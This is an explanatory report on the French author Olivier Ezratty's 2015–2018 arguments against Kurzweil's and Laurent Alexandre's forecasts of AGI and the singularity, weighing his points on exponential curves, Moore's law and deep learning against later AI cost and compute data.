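# Olivier Ezratty on artificial general intelligence, the singularity and transhumanism

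## Who Ezratty is and which forecasts he was answering

Olivier Ezratty is a French software engineer, author and consultant who writes the blog Opinions Libres ("free opinions"). Between 2015 and 2018, in long series of articles there and in free ebooks, he argued against forecasts of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. He also disputed that a "singularity" would soon follow, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change can no longer be predicted. The forecasters he answered by name included Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author whose date for the singularity is the best known, and Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon and entrepreneur who popularized the same themes in France. Ezratty disputed the forecasters' methods and dates, but did not claim that machines could never match human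 intelligence.

### Career and publications

Ezratty writes in *Bio en français* that he graduated from the École Centrale Paris, an engineering school, in 1985. That year he joined Sogitec, a subsidiary of the Dassault group, where he began developing publishing software for the first version of Windows. He moved to Microsoft France in 1990, launched the programming tool Visual Basic there in 1991 and the operating system Windows NT in 1993, and became director of marketing and communication in 1998. From 2001 he built up the company's developer relations division, which grew from 12 people to 45 in four years. Since 2005 he has been a self-employed author, teacher and consultant.

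His years in marketing influenced what he wrote about AI. He had already published six articles in 2014 on what he called the propaganda of innovation, and he saw much of the talk about AI as a new example of it, coming mainly from IBM and Google.

Ezratty started the blog in May 2006. He studied a series of technical fields and published long, free surveys of them. He covered digital television from 2005 to 2013, connected objects from 2011 to 2018, medical technology from 2012 to 2019 and AI from 2015 to 2021. He also wrote a yearly report on the CES electronics show in Las Vegas and a guide for startups that readers downloaded more than 400,000 times, according to *English bio and background* (Ezratty, 2006), a page he has kept up to date since.

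Ezratty's first ebook on AI came out on 17 May 2016. *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle… en ebook* (Ezratty, 2016) describes it as a 158-page revised and completed version of nine articles from that March, April and May, with a new part on chatbots. In one of the nine chapters, Ezratty discusses the structure of the brain and whether copying its contents into a computer is realistic. Another covers Moore's law, the empirical observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

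The successor, *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle* ("The uses of artificial intelligence"), appeared on 19 October 2017 with a more practical title and ran to 362 pages. In it, Ezratty (2017) said that he wanted to return to the present and help companies get the most out of the technology. He also said that the new edition let him correct a good number of errors of technique and judgement in the first one. That admission is relevant to the 2016 articles, which contain some of his most detailed arguments. Ezratty (2018), in *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle 2018*, counted more than 32,000 downloads of the 2017 book in about a year. Further editions followed in November 2018, November 2019 and 2021, the last of them at 742 pages (Ezratty 2021, *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle 2021*). From late 2017 to late 2021 he also taught a two-day introductory course on AI at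 Cap Gemini Institut, a training provider.

In *Les avancées de l’intelligence artificielle*, the article that opened the series, Ezratty (2016) told readers that he was not a specialist in AI and was learning as he went, mostly by reading widely in the literature. Eighteen months later, *Douze mythes de l’intelligence artificielle* listed twelve "myths" about AI, including the belief that the people who forecast its future are experts in it. Ezratty answered that most of these *prospectivistes*, his word for people who forecast the future of technology professionally, had never coded any AI. He included himself ("moi compris"), although he had looked closely at sample code for neural networks that recognise images.

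The complaint about credentials therefore applies to him as much as to his opponents, and he did not hide this. He referred readers who wanted a calmer view to researchers and authors with a better grasp of the science, including Yann LeCun, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris computer science professor who attacked the idea of the singularity in a 2017 book. Ezratty's own arguments depend on the evidence he cites, since he claims no other authority. He began exploring quantum technologies in 2018 and has worked only on them since 2021. His English biography now lists the AI ebooks under "Past topics".

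### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

In his 2016 article, Ezratty distinguished three levels of AI, using terms from the literature he was criticising. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) handles problems within one domain. He placed all the AI of the day in this category, including search engines, bank fraud detection, Siri, Google Translate and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AGI matches human intelligence in both level and versatility. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses people in every field, including creativity and social agility, and the singularity is the point at which it does so.

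Ezratty's description of AGI is demanding. It begins with abilities that most writers would accept, such as using language, seeing, remembering by association, judging, learning from books and experience, inventing, and coping with the unforeseen in a complex environment. He then says one can add the capacity to feel emotions and sense those of others, to have desires, and to manage one's impulses. A system that could perform every intellectual task a person can, but felt nothing, would be an AGI in the sense used here, though it would not satisfy his longer list. To understand how far off he thought AGI was, readers need to know which of the two he meant each time.

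He was uneasy about the third level, ASI, for a different reason. Machines already outdid any human at memory, he wrote, so ASI would be a mixture of fields in which machines had overtaken people long ago and fields in which they had not yet done so but would ("et le deviendra"). This shows that he relied little on the claim that machines cannot match human intelligence.

### The singularity and transhumanism

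The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function or a curve loses its regularity. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, credit the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann with one of the first discussions of the idea in its present sense, drawing on a text that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Von Neumann meant a moment when technical progress becomes so fast and complicated that people can no longer anticipate or understand it. Leroux and Larivée, who are strongly critical of the idea, think the borrowed term makes it look scientific when there is little evidence for it.

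In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ezratty also cites, argued that a machine that beats people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The better machine could then design one better still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge pointed to 2023 as the date for such a machine, and Leroux and Larivée report that he later said he would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2030.

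Transhumanism, a separate idea often associated with the singularity, is the movement to extend human life and abilities beyond their biological limits through technology. Ezratty (2015), in *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité*, describes a programme that would first cure the common fatal diseases, above all cancers, then replace lost functions and organs with bionic ones, and finally raise the mental and physical powers of healthy people. Its adherents ultimately want humans to become nearly immortal and partly machine. The programme is linked to the singularity because a superhuman AI could make the medical discoveries required. Ezratty objected to this link in 2016 because biology still advances through slow experiments on living tissue, and faster computers do not make cells grow faster.

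### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil joined the two ideas and gave them dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029 by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. He set the singularity at 2045.

Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart because they mark different events. In 2029, he expects one machine to match one person. The singularity, as he defines it, comes when the machines built in a single year have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He estimates the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which makes 10²⁶ for ten billion people. Extrapolating from the price of computing, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion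 times the capacity of all those brains.

Kurzweil has not moved either date. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel he published in 2024, he still gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, although Leroux and Larivée, citing a 2023 source, write that he recently brought the singularity forward to 2030.

Ezratty's 2015 article gives the forecast more loosely, as the creation of machines more intelligent than humans "around the years 2030-40". That window falls between Kurzweil's two dates, and Ezratty treats the two forecasts as one. He knew the later date by 2018, when he referred to endless discussions of a singularity in 2045. The looseness matters a little, because arguing against human-level AI in 2029 requires different evidence from arguing against a billionfold surplus of machine intelligence in 2045.

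Kurzweil was not the only forecaster with a timetable. The forecasts Ezratty collected in 2016 put AGI anywhere between 2030 and 2100, with ASI a few decades later. He wondered what would explain the delay between the two, given how fast hardware was supposed to improve. This is a fair question for the forecasters as a group, though Kurzweil's arithmetic contains an answer.

Ezratty mocked Kurzweil, calling him the reigning pope of the singularity in 2016 and its prince consort in 2017. He noted that the press presented Kurzweil as the head of all research or all engineering at Google, when he ran a team of about twenty people and did not lead either of the company's two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Ezratty admitted that this point was anecdotal. His main objection was to the exponential curves, which rested on the assumption that computing power would keep multiplying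 by the same factor in each equal period and would increase intelligence as it grew.

### The French scene and Laurent Alexandre

These ideas already had a small organised following in France when Ezratty took them up. Transvision 2014, a conference on the singularity and transhumanism, took place in Paris in November 2014. The organisers were the Association Française Transhumaniste, another association called fiXience, and Traces, a discussion group at the engineering school ESPCI. Ezratty recommended the recordings because they showed what he saw as an emerging divide between people who trusted in technical progress and people who stressed its dangers.

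The transhumanist movement had almost no political presence. In the United States, Zoltan Istvan, the founder of a transhumanist party, was running for president as an independent. In 2015 Ezratty found that the party's French equivalent consisted of a Facebook page with 80 likes. He joked that "the political exponential, if there is one" was only beginning. He thought most self-declared transhumanists were ideologues rather than scientists or entrepreneurs.

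Business circles were more receptive. Michel Lévy-Provençal, who ran the TEDx talks in Paris, spent time in early 2015 at Singularity University, a Californian institution with funding from Google, and came back enthusiastic. He soon organized a weekend of talks at Chambord, whose speakers included the head of Singularity University. Ezratty looked through the university's recent startup projects, which included a cheap landmine detector and a sensor for sexually transmitted diseases. He judged them more useful to society than the projects from other accelerators, and noted that few of them involved anything exponential.

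Laurent Alexandre made AI a subject of everyday conversation in France. According to Aspen France's *Laurent Alexandre*, he trained as a surgeon and urologist and holds degrees from Sciences Po, the business school HEC and ENA, the school that then trained senior civil servants. He co-founded Doctissimo, a popular health website, and after its sale chaired DNAVision, a genome-sequencing company. His books include *La Mort de la mort*, about the end of death.

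Parliament heard Alexandre twice while preparing a report on AI, in private on 9 November 2016 and in public on 19 January 2017 (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*). At the public hearing he spoke as an entrepreneur, in the session on political, social and economic questions; Ganascia had spoken earlier, in the session on the technology. A twenty-minute, fixed-camera film of Alexandre's contribution then reached a million views on Facebook in a week, according to *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), a profile in L'Obs by the journalist Sophie Fay. Fay also reported that he charged between 5,000 and 12,000 euros a talk. He described himself to her as a populariser at most.

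Alexandre's argument differs in emphasis from Kurzweil's forecast. According to L'Obs, Alexandre saw a near future in which computing, medicine and nanotechnology make human beings either all-powerful and immortal or the slaves of an AI they no longer control. The only dated forecast in that account is narrower. It says that within ten years, by 2027, a computer's opinion would be more reliable than a radiologist's. He held that the threat to jobs came from AI and not from robots, because robots are slow and expensive to build, whereas AI costs nothing and grows exponentially.

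He rejected a universal basic income as the response. He wanted instead to "educate our children, our biological brains" so that they complement AI as closely as possible, which he called "the only way to make ourselves indispensable". He said this had to be done quickly because Asian school systems were pulling ahead. He also warned of China's large technology companies, which he considered as formidable as the American ones and less concerned about ethics.

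He has continued to speak about education and European decline. In *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, an interview with Technologist, he predicted that Europeans, unprepared for the upheaval, would become "useful idiots for artificial intelligence". In *Laurent Alexandre*, a later 21News interview about a book he had co-written, he accused universities of sending the young to the slaughter by training them for jobs that AI had already made obsolete.

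This requires AI to improve very fast, but it doesn't require a singularity in 2045. At the 2017 summer conference of Medef, the French employers' federation, Alexandre said that the productivity of AI was multiplying by 100 every year. Ezratty quoted the claim that September and asked what unit Alexandre was measuring it in.

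## 2015 to 2017: do exponential curves lead to the singularity?

Ezratty began asking forecasters what they were measuring two years before he put the question to Alexandre. In April 2015 he published a three-part series, "La dérive des exponentielles" ("The drift of the exponentials"), about the growth curves that Kurzweil and others used to justify their dates. Curves for solar panels prompted the series, because he doubted that panels could improve the way microprocessors do. He concluded that exponential progress is real but has "hiccups" (*hoquets*). It slows down and speeds up for reasons that a smooth curve doesn't show, and anyone extending the curve needs to know those reasons.

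### Three versions of Moore's law

In the opening article, *La dérive des exponentielles 1/3* (Opinions Libres, 2015), Ezratty distinguished three claims that people call Moore's law. The oldest is that the density of semiconductors doubles every year at constant cost. The best known is that transistor counts double every two years, and he insisted on two years rather than the often-quoted 18 months. The loosest covers any technical or economic quantity, such as cost, speed or storage, that doubles or halves every 18 to 24 months. He regarded such extensions as conjectures with purely empirical support, and they also let forecasters choose whichever curve suits their message.

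The choice of version matters over a decade. Doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, every 18 months by about 100, and every year by 1,024. In 2016 Ezratty found the yearly version in *Tomorrowland*, a book by the American writer Steven Kotler, who used it to argue that people alive today would see their minds stored in silicon.

### Chips, solar panels and DNA

Ezratty's first case was the microprocessor. Transistor counts were still rising on schedule in 2015, but clock speeds had levelled off at around 4 GHz. Manufacturers had reached 14 nanometres and planned to go down to 5. Below that, he expected quantum effects, heat and current leakage to obstruct CMOS, the chip technology then in use. The extreme ultraviolet machines needed for finer engraving were already several years late. Adding processor cores helped only where software could divide up the work, and an ordinary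 phone app could not use more than two. He also listed developments that could speed up progress again. Graphene transistors might raise clock speeds from 3 GHz to 50 or even 400, and optical circuits might bring similar gains, although they were about two decades behind in miniaturisation.

Ezratty treated solar panels as a different case in *La dérive des exponentielles 2/3* (Opinions Libres, 2015). The price of photovoltaic cells had fallen to about €0.36 per watt, but their efficiency could not grow exponentially, because no cell can convert more than 100% of the light it receives. He put the theoretical limit at 60%, the best laboratory result at 45% and common panels at about 20%. Much of the fall in price came from moving production to China, economies of scale and reusing old chip-making equipment. He joked that one could draw the same curve for the cost of electric drills.

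He then pointed out that the famous curve covered only bare cells. An installed panel cost at least ten times as much per watt as its cells, and he thought the other 90% (frames, fittings, work on the roof) hardly changed. If a system costs 100 and its cells cost 10, even free cells would only reduce the total to 90. The argument depends on the other costs staying the same, and Ezratty allowed that they could fall where labour, land and materials were cheaper. By October 2015, he was writing in *La banalisation des exponentielles et des disruptions* (Opinions Libres, 2015) that solar electricity already cost about the same as coal power over the long term.

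DNA sequencing had the most erratic curve of the three. As Ezratty recounts in *La dérive des exponentielles 3/3* (Opinions Libres, 2015), the first human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars to sequence. Costs fell sharply from about 2006, when laboratories replaced the original Sanger method with newer ones. In 2012 people were predicting a genome for under $100, but progress then almost stopped. Illumina, which held about 70% of the market, advertised a genome for less than $1,000 in 2015, but Ezratty thought the full cost was nearer $3,000.

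He gave technical and commercial reasons for the stall. The next generation of sequencing methods was hard to perfect, and Illumina earned a steady income from consumables for its machines. Demand was also weak outside research, because a $100 genotyping test, which checks known points in the genome, already gave consumers most of the information they could act on. He used this case to answer Kotler's other claim, that biotechnology was advancing five times faster than Moore's law. That speed applied only to the cost of sequencing, and only between 2007 and 2011.

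Ezratty concluded from the three cases that mass consumer use does the most to sustain exponential progress. Sales of computers, phones and connected objects had funded decades of work on chips, but nothing comparable was yet funding sequencing.

### Curves that start alike

Ezratty ends the series by warning that some curves begin like exponentials and then change shape. Google searches for the social network "myspace" shot up between 2004 and 2006, flattened, and collapsed around 2009 as Facebook took over. He called this a Gaussian, or bell curve, and thought it typical of products that are replaced by newer ones. In his October article he added curves that level off at a ceiling, which he called asymptotes. The share of households owning a device cannot pass 100%, and growth in Facebook's user numbers had already gone from exponential to linear.

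The mathematics of the standard S-shaped curve supports him. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is still 90% of its original value, and ordinary noise in the data can easily hide the difference. People who have only the early figures therefore cannot estimate the ceiling from them and have to know what is driving the growth.

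But this also works against confident sceptics, because early data cannot show that a ceiling is near. Ezratty did not claim otherwise. He wrote in the October article that exponentials are useful for anticipating critical thresholds, such as the hypothetical day when AI reaches the level of the various components of human intelligence. He added that AI might then multiply very quickly and raise "a real existential question" for humans.

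### Computers and brains on one scale

A common chart in the singularity literature plots processor power over time against the power of a human brain. Ezratty thought such charts made little sense because they compare raw power and ignore architecture. He likened this to comparing the flying ability of an aircraft carrier with that of its planes.

He described the brain as an extremely slow computer, running at about 100 Hz, but a massively parallel one. It has 100 billion neurons and a thousand times as many synapses, the connections between them. It also receives input in parallel, with a million connections in the optic nerve between the eye and the brain, whereas the camera sensor of a phone, in his example, sent its image to the processor one piece at a time over three wires. In 2017 he added that the charts put human and machine intelligence on a single dimension, even though calculation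 is nearly all a computer does and only a small part of what the brain does.

Ezratty and Kurzweil roughly agree on how many operations a second one brain performs, but they disagree about the number's significance. Ezratty's own figures of 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 cycles a second give 10¹⁶ operations a second, which matches Kurzweil's estimate.

Ezratty has the better case against the chart, but a difference in architecture is not a barrier in itself, because a fast machine can imitate a slow parallel one by taking the steps in turn. For example, one wire that switches 100 million times a second can carry as many signals as a million fibres at 100 Hz. Ezratty himself noted in 2016 that chips slowed down a thousandfold would still run far faster than the brain. The chart also leaves out what the machine should compute. Kurzweil treated that as a separate problem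 and expected detailed study of the brain to solve it, so the forecast rests on a second assumption that the chart doesn't show.

### Kurzweil's reply, and how far Ezratty accepts it

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answers the objection that silicon has limits by treating the integrated circuit as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improves along an S-shaped curve. As the curve levels off, the pressure to find a replacement grows until a new technology takes over. On this view, exponential growth continues across the whole series, even after Moore's law ends for silicon.

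Ezratty accepted a good deal of this. In 2015 he called optical computing the very beginning of another exponential, and said that new architectures would let the industry leave the CMOS curve in which it was "a bit stuck". He also expected that, if one takes a mechanical and chemical view of intelligence, humans would one day reproduce it with machines. In 2016 he set out the candidates at length:

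- chips with still smaller transistors, such as the 7-nanometre test chip that IBM and GlobalFoundries made in 2015;
- specialised processors, including the graphics chips (GPUs) that already ran neural networks for image recognition;
- graphene transistors, which IBM had run at 155 GHz in 2011 but nobody could yet make at a reasonable price;
- optical processors, whose components were still around 200 nanometres across;
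- quantum computers, for certain classes of problem only;
- molecular computers, which existed only in laboratories.

He regarded all of them as long-term prospects. His disagreement with Kurzweil is therefore about timing and cost. A replacement has to be ready when progress in the old technology levels off, and nothing guarantees this. It also has to be affordable. Ezratty cited an extrapolation in which a supercomputer with the power of a brain would cost more than Germany's yearly output.

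The cost of DNA sequencing plunged when new methods replaced the Sanger process, as Kurzweil would predict. But it then stayed flat for years while the next generation of methods proved hard to bring out of the laboratory. A pause like that would matter little if the singularity were only expected eventually, but it matters a lot if the date is 2045.

### The steps on the way

In his May 2015 essay on the industrial strategies of the singularity, published six weeks after the series, Ezratty discussed how politicians should respond to it. He wrote that the singularity was perhaps a fantasy, but that technology was gradually moving towards it. He expected the intermediate steps to change society more than twenty years of the consumer internet had, and people to feel the effects within ten years.

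In Ezratty's view, digital technology was already destroying more jobs than it created, and the next to go would be those of knowledge workers and other white-collar staff, along with many in health care. He expected gradual losses and doubted that work would ever disappear. It would shift towards highly qualified people who build and maintain the machines, and low-skilled people who do whatever is too difficult or expensive to automate. In 2016 he repeated that large upheavals in employment did not require a singularity, or even AGI, because so many jobs consist of repetitive tasks. But he was cautious about the pace. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn had announced a million factory robots in 2011 and had installed about 50,000 four years later.

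The ten years ended in May 2025. By then, OpenAI had been selling general access to its large language models for three and a half years, so an important step did arrive within that period. This does not show whether he was right about the number of jobs.

Ezratty's political argument in the essay was that France was preparing for the wrong contest. The state worried about the fate of the video site Dailymotion and French alternatives to Google, while public bodies promoted startups with little technology in them. He didn't think France could leave everything to entrepreneurs either, because this kind of research takes too long to pay off. He asked who in France would finance a quantum computing startup.

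He proposed long-term projects in health, robotics and AI, preferably European ones modelled on Airbus or CERN's particle accelerator. He also wanted tax incentives for long-term corporate research, looser rules where the precautionary principle blocked innovation, and more scientists advising the government. He admitted that such lists were mostly wishful thinking. Still, someone who thought AI was mainly hype would be unlikely to propose all this, and the proposals show how much he expected from AI well short of AGI.

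### AlphaGo and Moore's law in 2016

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. That May, Ezratty wrote that this victory and IBM Watson's 2011 win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* gave a partly false impression of great leaps. He argued that the progress was modest and confined to very specialised fields, and that each record combined better hardware, storage and software. He thought machines were still far from reproducing the full variety of human reasoning but could eventually do so, because the brain is "only a machine" and can be imitated.

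In the same article, he tested whether consumer products had kept pace with Moore's law. Doubling every two years should have made a 2016 laptop 32 times better than its 2006 equivalent. He compared two high-end Asus models and found that nothing had improved that much. The processor was 3.7 times faster, graphics 12 times and Wi-Fi 24 times, while the battery had barely changed. Home broadband could go ten years without improving, then become 83 times faster when fibre was installed. He noticed that Kurzweil's chart of computing power had not been updated since 2006, and wondered whether growth had slowed.

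The iPhone's processor became 18 times faster between 2007 and 2015, slightly more than the 16-fold gain that doubling every two years requires. Yet Ezratty concluded that everything except mobile data speeds had fallen far short of that rate.

Laptops and phones were also a poor test for AI. Ezratty set aside the impressive curves for supercomputers because those machines are built one at a time on almost unlimited budgets. Companies have since developed their leading AI models in much the same way, on very large, expensive installations. He partly anticipated this when he observed that heavy computation was moving to cloud servers and that specialised chips suited neural networks.

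His remarks on software have aged better. He wrote that the Moore's law of algorithms was the hardest to assess, and that nobody measured it although much of digital progress came from algorithms. He added that someone would have to develop a way to benchmark AI systems, which he called a job of the future.

### A hundredfold a year

Ezratty checked Alexandre's claim of a hundredfold gain every year by comparing two successive generations of Nvidia GPUs, Pascal from 2016 and Volta from 2017. The raw gain ranged from 1.8-fold to 9.3-fold, depending on the calculation. In practice, a standard image-recognition network trained 2.4 times faster on Volta and ran 3.7 times faster once trained.

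That is good progress for a year, but nowhere near 100. He suggested reaching 100 by running 40 of the new chips in parallel. Since 40 times 2.4 is 96, training would be about a hundred times faster than on one old chip if the software divided the work well, but the buyer would have to pay for 40 chips.

Adding more chips can't keep producing a hundredfold gain every year. If chips improved 2.4-fold every year, their number would still have to grow about 42-fold each year, reaching some 72,000 times the original number after three years. However, Ezratty's test covers only hardware, while Alexandre had spoken of productivity, which could also include better algorithms. Alexandre gave no unit for productivity, so nobody could say how much the algorithms added.

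### How fast AI has become cheaper

Researchers now measure something closer to productivity. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year, which they estimate is four times faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and six times faster than that of computing power. In the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the main measurements begin in 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

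In one example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price therefore fell roughly 80-fold a year, not far from Alexandre's figure of 100. But prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate slows to 4.7-fold, as Ezratty would have expected.

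The result also depends heavily on the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices for more than 3,000 models, adjusted them for quality, and found that they roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text per task, and usage grew faster than unit prices fell. Ezratty argued much the same about hardware in 2017, saying that as machines got cheaper, AI systems needed more of them and the two effects balanced out.

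These price figures cannot be compared directly with his 2.4, which refers to chip speed, the amount of calculation one device does in a second. The price of a fixed score also reflects better algorithms, smaller models and competition between sellers, so it can drop sharply while chips improve slowly. It shows how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, so a 13-fold fall in price does not mean that the best model is 13 times more capable.

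Total training compute, meaning all the calculation that goes into making a model, is different again because a company can raise it simply by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growth in compute, for both training and use, as the main driver of AI progress. Much of that growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums also cover serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to spending on training.

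Ezratty's 40 chips in parallel were so closer to the industry's actual method than he probably intended. His distinction between technical and economic causes of growth also applies to them. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling from its present rate of about $40 billion a year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year by 2030. Chips could keep getting cheaper and algorithms could keep improving after spending growth slowed, but total compute would then grow more slowly than it does now.

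## 2017 and 2018: why he denied that general AI is the next step

Ezratty disputed the idea that more computing power leads to AGI in his 29 September 2017 article on twelve myths about AI, the same article in which he questioned Alexandre's hundredfold gain. The eighth myth is that narrow AI automatically leads to AGI, and that AGI leads almost at once to superhuman AI. He called this a dogma that treats AGI as the outcome of a mindless application ("l'application bête") of Moore's law.

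His objections appear under several of the twelve myths and do not all support the same conclusion. A sceptic can think that AGI is impossible, that it is far off, or only that it will not follow automatically from progress already under way. Ezratty did not argue that it was impossible. He listed "is it a fantasy?" among the questions about AGI in the outline of his October 2017 ebook, and in the 2018 edition he also asked whether projects to reproduce the brain could succeed.

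### One scale for intelligence

Ezratty objected that forecasters rank people and machines on a single axis of raw computing power, the same objection he had made to the charts of processors and brains. In *Ces startups qui veulent bidouiller le cerveau*, Ezratty (2017) had already cited the American technology writer Kevin Kelly, who considers AGI a myth because no single exponential scale can measure intelligence. Ezratty himself drew a milder conclusion, that machines already far outdid people in many fields without having a superhuman intelligence, and that the abilities of people and machines complement each other.

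If abilities are separate, progress in one does not guarantee progress in another, so AGI is not inevitable. But it could still be possible, or even near, because engineers might add the missing abilities one at a time. Believers in AGI can also reply that they do not need a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that can do every intellectual task a person can is an AGI, however many separate abilities those tasks require.

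A single large language model now answers questions in mathematics, science and many other fields, so abilities that Ezratty treated as separate have to some extent improved together. This doesn't show that the remaining abilities will improve with them.

### What nobody yet knows about the brain

Ezratty also argued that forecasters ignore discoveries showing that the brain is more complex than previously thought. Neurons might be far more complicated than researchers had estimated 10 or 15 years earlier, and nobody could yet describe precisely how memory works. When such discoveries come in, he wrote, believers in the sequence at most postpone their predicted date.

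He had described one such dispute in his May 2017 article. In October 2015, the biologist Kenneth Miller argued in the *New York Times* that uploading a brain to a computer was a long way off, partly because thousands of different proteins affect how neurons work. Three advocates of brain emulation replied the same month, citing research that they thought justified more optimism. Ezratty reported that opinions were divided. He also described the Human Brain Project, a controversial European programme with about €1 billion in funding, which planned to simulate nervous systems step by step, from a worm's to a human's. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

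This argument is about timing and applies only to people who expect to reach AGI by copying the brain. Kurzweil is one of them, since he relied on detailed study of the brain to supply the software. But the companies that built today's large language models took networks that only loosely resemble the brain and trained them on enormous amounts of text, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain memory, and found out afterwards what the networks could do.

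### Senses, body and energy

Ezratty wrote that human intelligence also depends on the senses and on a person's experience and perception of the world. He thought the senses of humans, and even of other mammals, were harder to imitate than some intellectual abilities. He complained that people who compare brains with computers always discuss the cortex and neglect the cerebellum, which has four times as many neurons and controls learned automatic skills such as walking, cycling, driving and grasping. The brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than the AI systems of the time used.

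Whether this counts against AGI depends on the definition. This report defines AGI by intellectual tasks, so a machine that cannot ride a bicycle could still qualify. A system without a body would be much further from meeting Ezratty's longer list of 2016, which included feeling emotions and having desires. He gave no reason why machines could never have senses or bodies, and he noted that robots were beginning to learn to move by repeated trials.

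A good reply is that people have written down much of what they learned through their bodies, and a machine can learn some of it from their text. It remains unclear how much is lost in the process. Machines' success in mathematics does little to settle this, because mathematics depends less on the senses than almost any other human activity. Ezratty expected machines to acquire some intellectual abilities before the senses.

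Energy use is a weaker objection because it concerns a system's cost, not its abilities. Elsewhere in the same article, Ezratty wrote that AI does not need to be free to compete with people, and that it is already a revolution if it costs a tenth as much as its human equivalent. An employer would compare that cost with a worker's wages rather than with the brain's 20 watts.

### Statistics without meaning

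Ezratty's most technical objection concerned deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on examples. He told readers to take the word "deep" literally, as referring to the number of layers rather than to depth of understanding. He argued that such networks have a purely statistical view of the objects they process, without grasping their meaning or analysing them, and so can solve only certain classes of problem. He qualified this with "at least with the current state of the art" ("tout du moins avec l'état de l'art actuel").

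He thought these limits applied to deep learning, not to AI as a whole. The field also includes symbolic methods, in which programmers write explicit rules and a program draws conclusions from them. These methods received less attention once deep learning became fashionable, but he thought the best systems often combined several techniques. His objection therefore suggests that AGI is distant if researchers rely only on the deep learning of 2017, but leaves open the possibility that a combination of methods or a better kind of network could achieve it.

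Ezratty had himself given reasons to expect neural networks to improve. In discussing his first myth, he denied that the algorithms had stood still for twenty years and wrote that deep learning had changed constantly since 2006. For example, networks had been able to label several objects in one image efficiently only since 2015. He then listed seven techniques and designs for networks with memory, used mainly for language. The list did not include the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in June 2017 and which later became the basis of large language models.

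Ezratty's claim about meaning is hard to test because it is ambiguous. No exam result can refute him if he meant that a network has no inner understanding, but test results can count against him if he meant that it cannot handle the logical structure of a problem. By January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer most of the PhD-level science questions it was tested on. This is some evidence against the second reading, because hard questions usually take several steps of reasoning, though a score alone does not show how a model reached its answers.

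### Human knowledge and supervision

The fourth myth Ezratty described was that AI trains itself instantly. He said that training a system with a single function took hours, days or weeks, and that data scientists had to choose the statistical models, set the size of the networks and test them repeatedly. He therefore regarded talk of self-learning systems as an illusion.

The systems also depended on knowledge that people had gathered over a long time. AlphaGo had used 150,000 games by the world's best players, and medical systems used the research of thousands of specialists. He called AI a "free rider" on this work, and it could inherit the work's mistakes too. Discussing IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system meant to recommend cancer treatments, he cited a 2012 finding that 90% of the results from 53 major cancer studies could not be reproduced. He thought a system that learned from such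 studies would be of little use and might be dangerous. Watson and its competitors did much better at medical images, which require less understanding of complex biology.

Ezratty thought machines still lacked an intellectual equivalent of learning by experiment, in particular the ability to reason by analogy. He wrote that some AIs might one day acquire high-level knowledge by interacting with the physical world, and that researchers and startups were working on it. His 2017 assessment suggests that AGI was not close but leaves open how quickly that might change.

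The AlphaGo example became outdated within three weeks. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are exact and a program can tell for certain who has won, whereas most work offers no such signal. One general reply to the "free rider" charge is that human experts also learn from other people's work, so dependence on inherited knowledge separates machines from people only if the machines can add nothing to it.

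AlphaGo Zero did add something, by finding strong moves without human examples. Large language models depend more on inherited knowledge, since they learn mainly from text that people wrote. Ezratty's point about supervision still partly applies to them. One trained model can do many tasks, so nobody has to build a new system for each function, but developers still choose the data, design the training and test the results.

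### Who can forecast AI?

Ezratty thought that most speakers on AI talked about its future without knowing how it worked. He was appalled by a recorded talk in which a retired telecommunications engineer showed a slide with the logo of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and admitted that he had no idea what it did.

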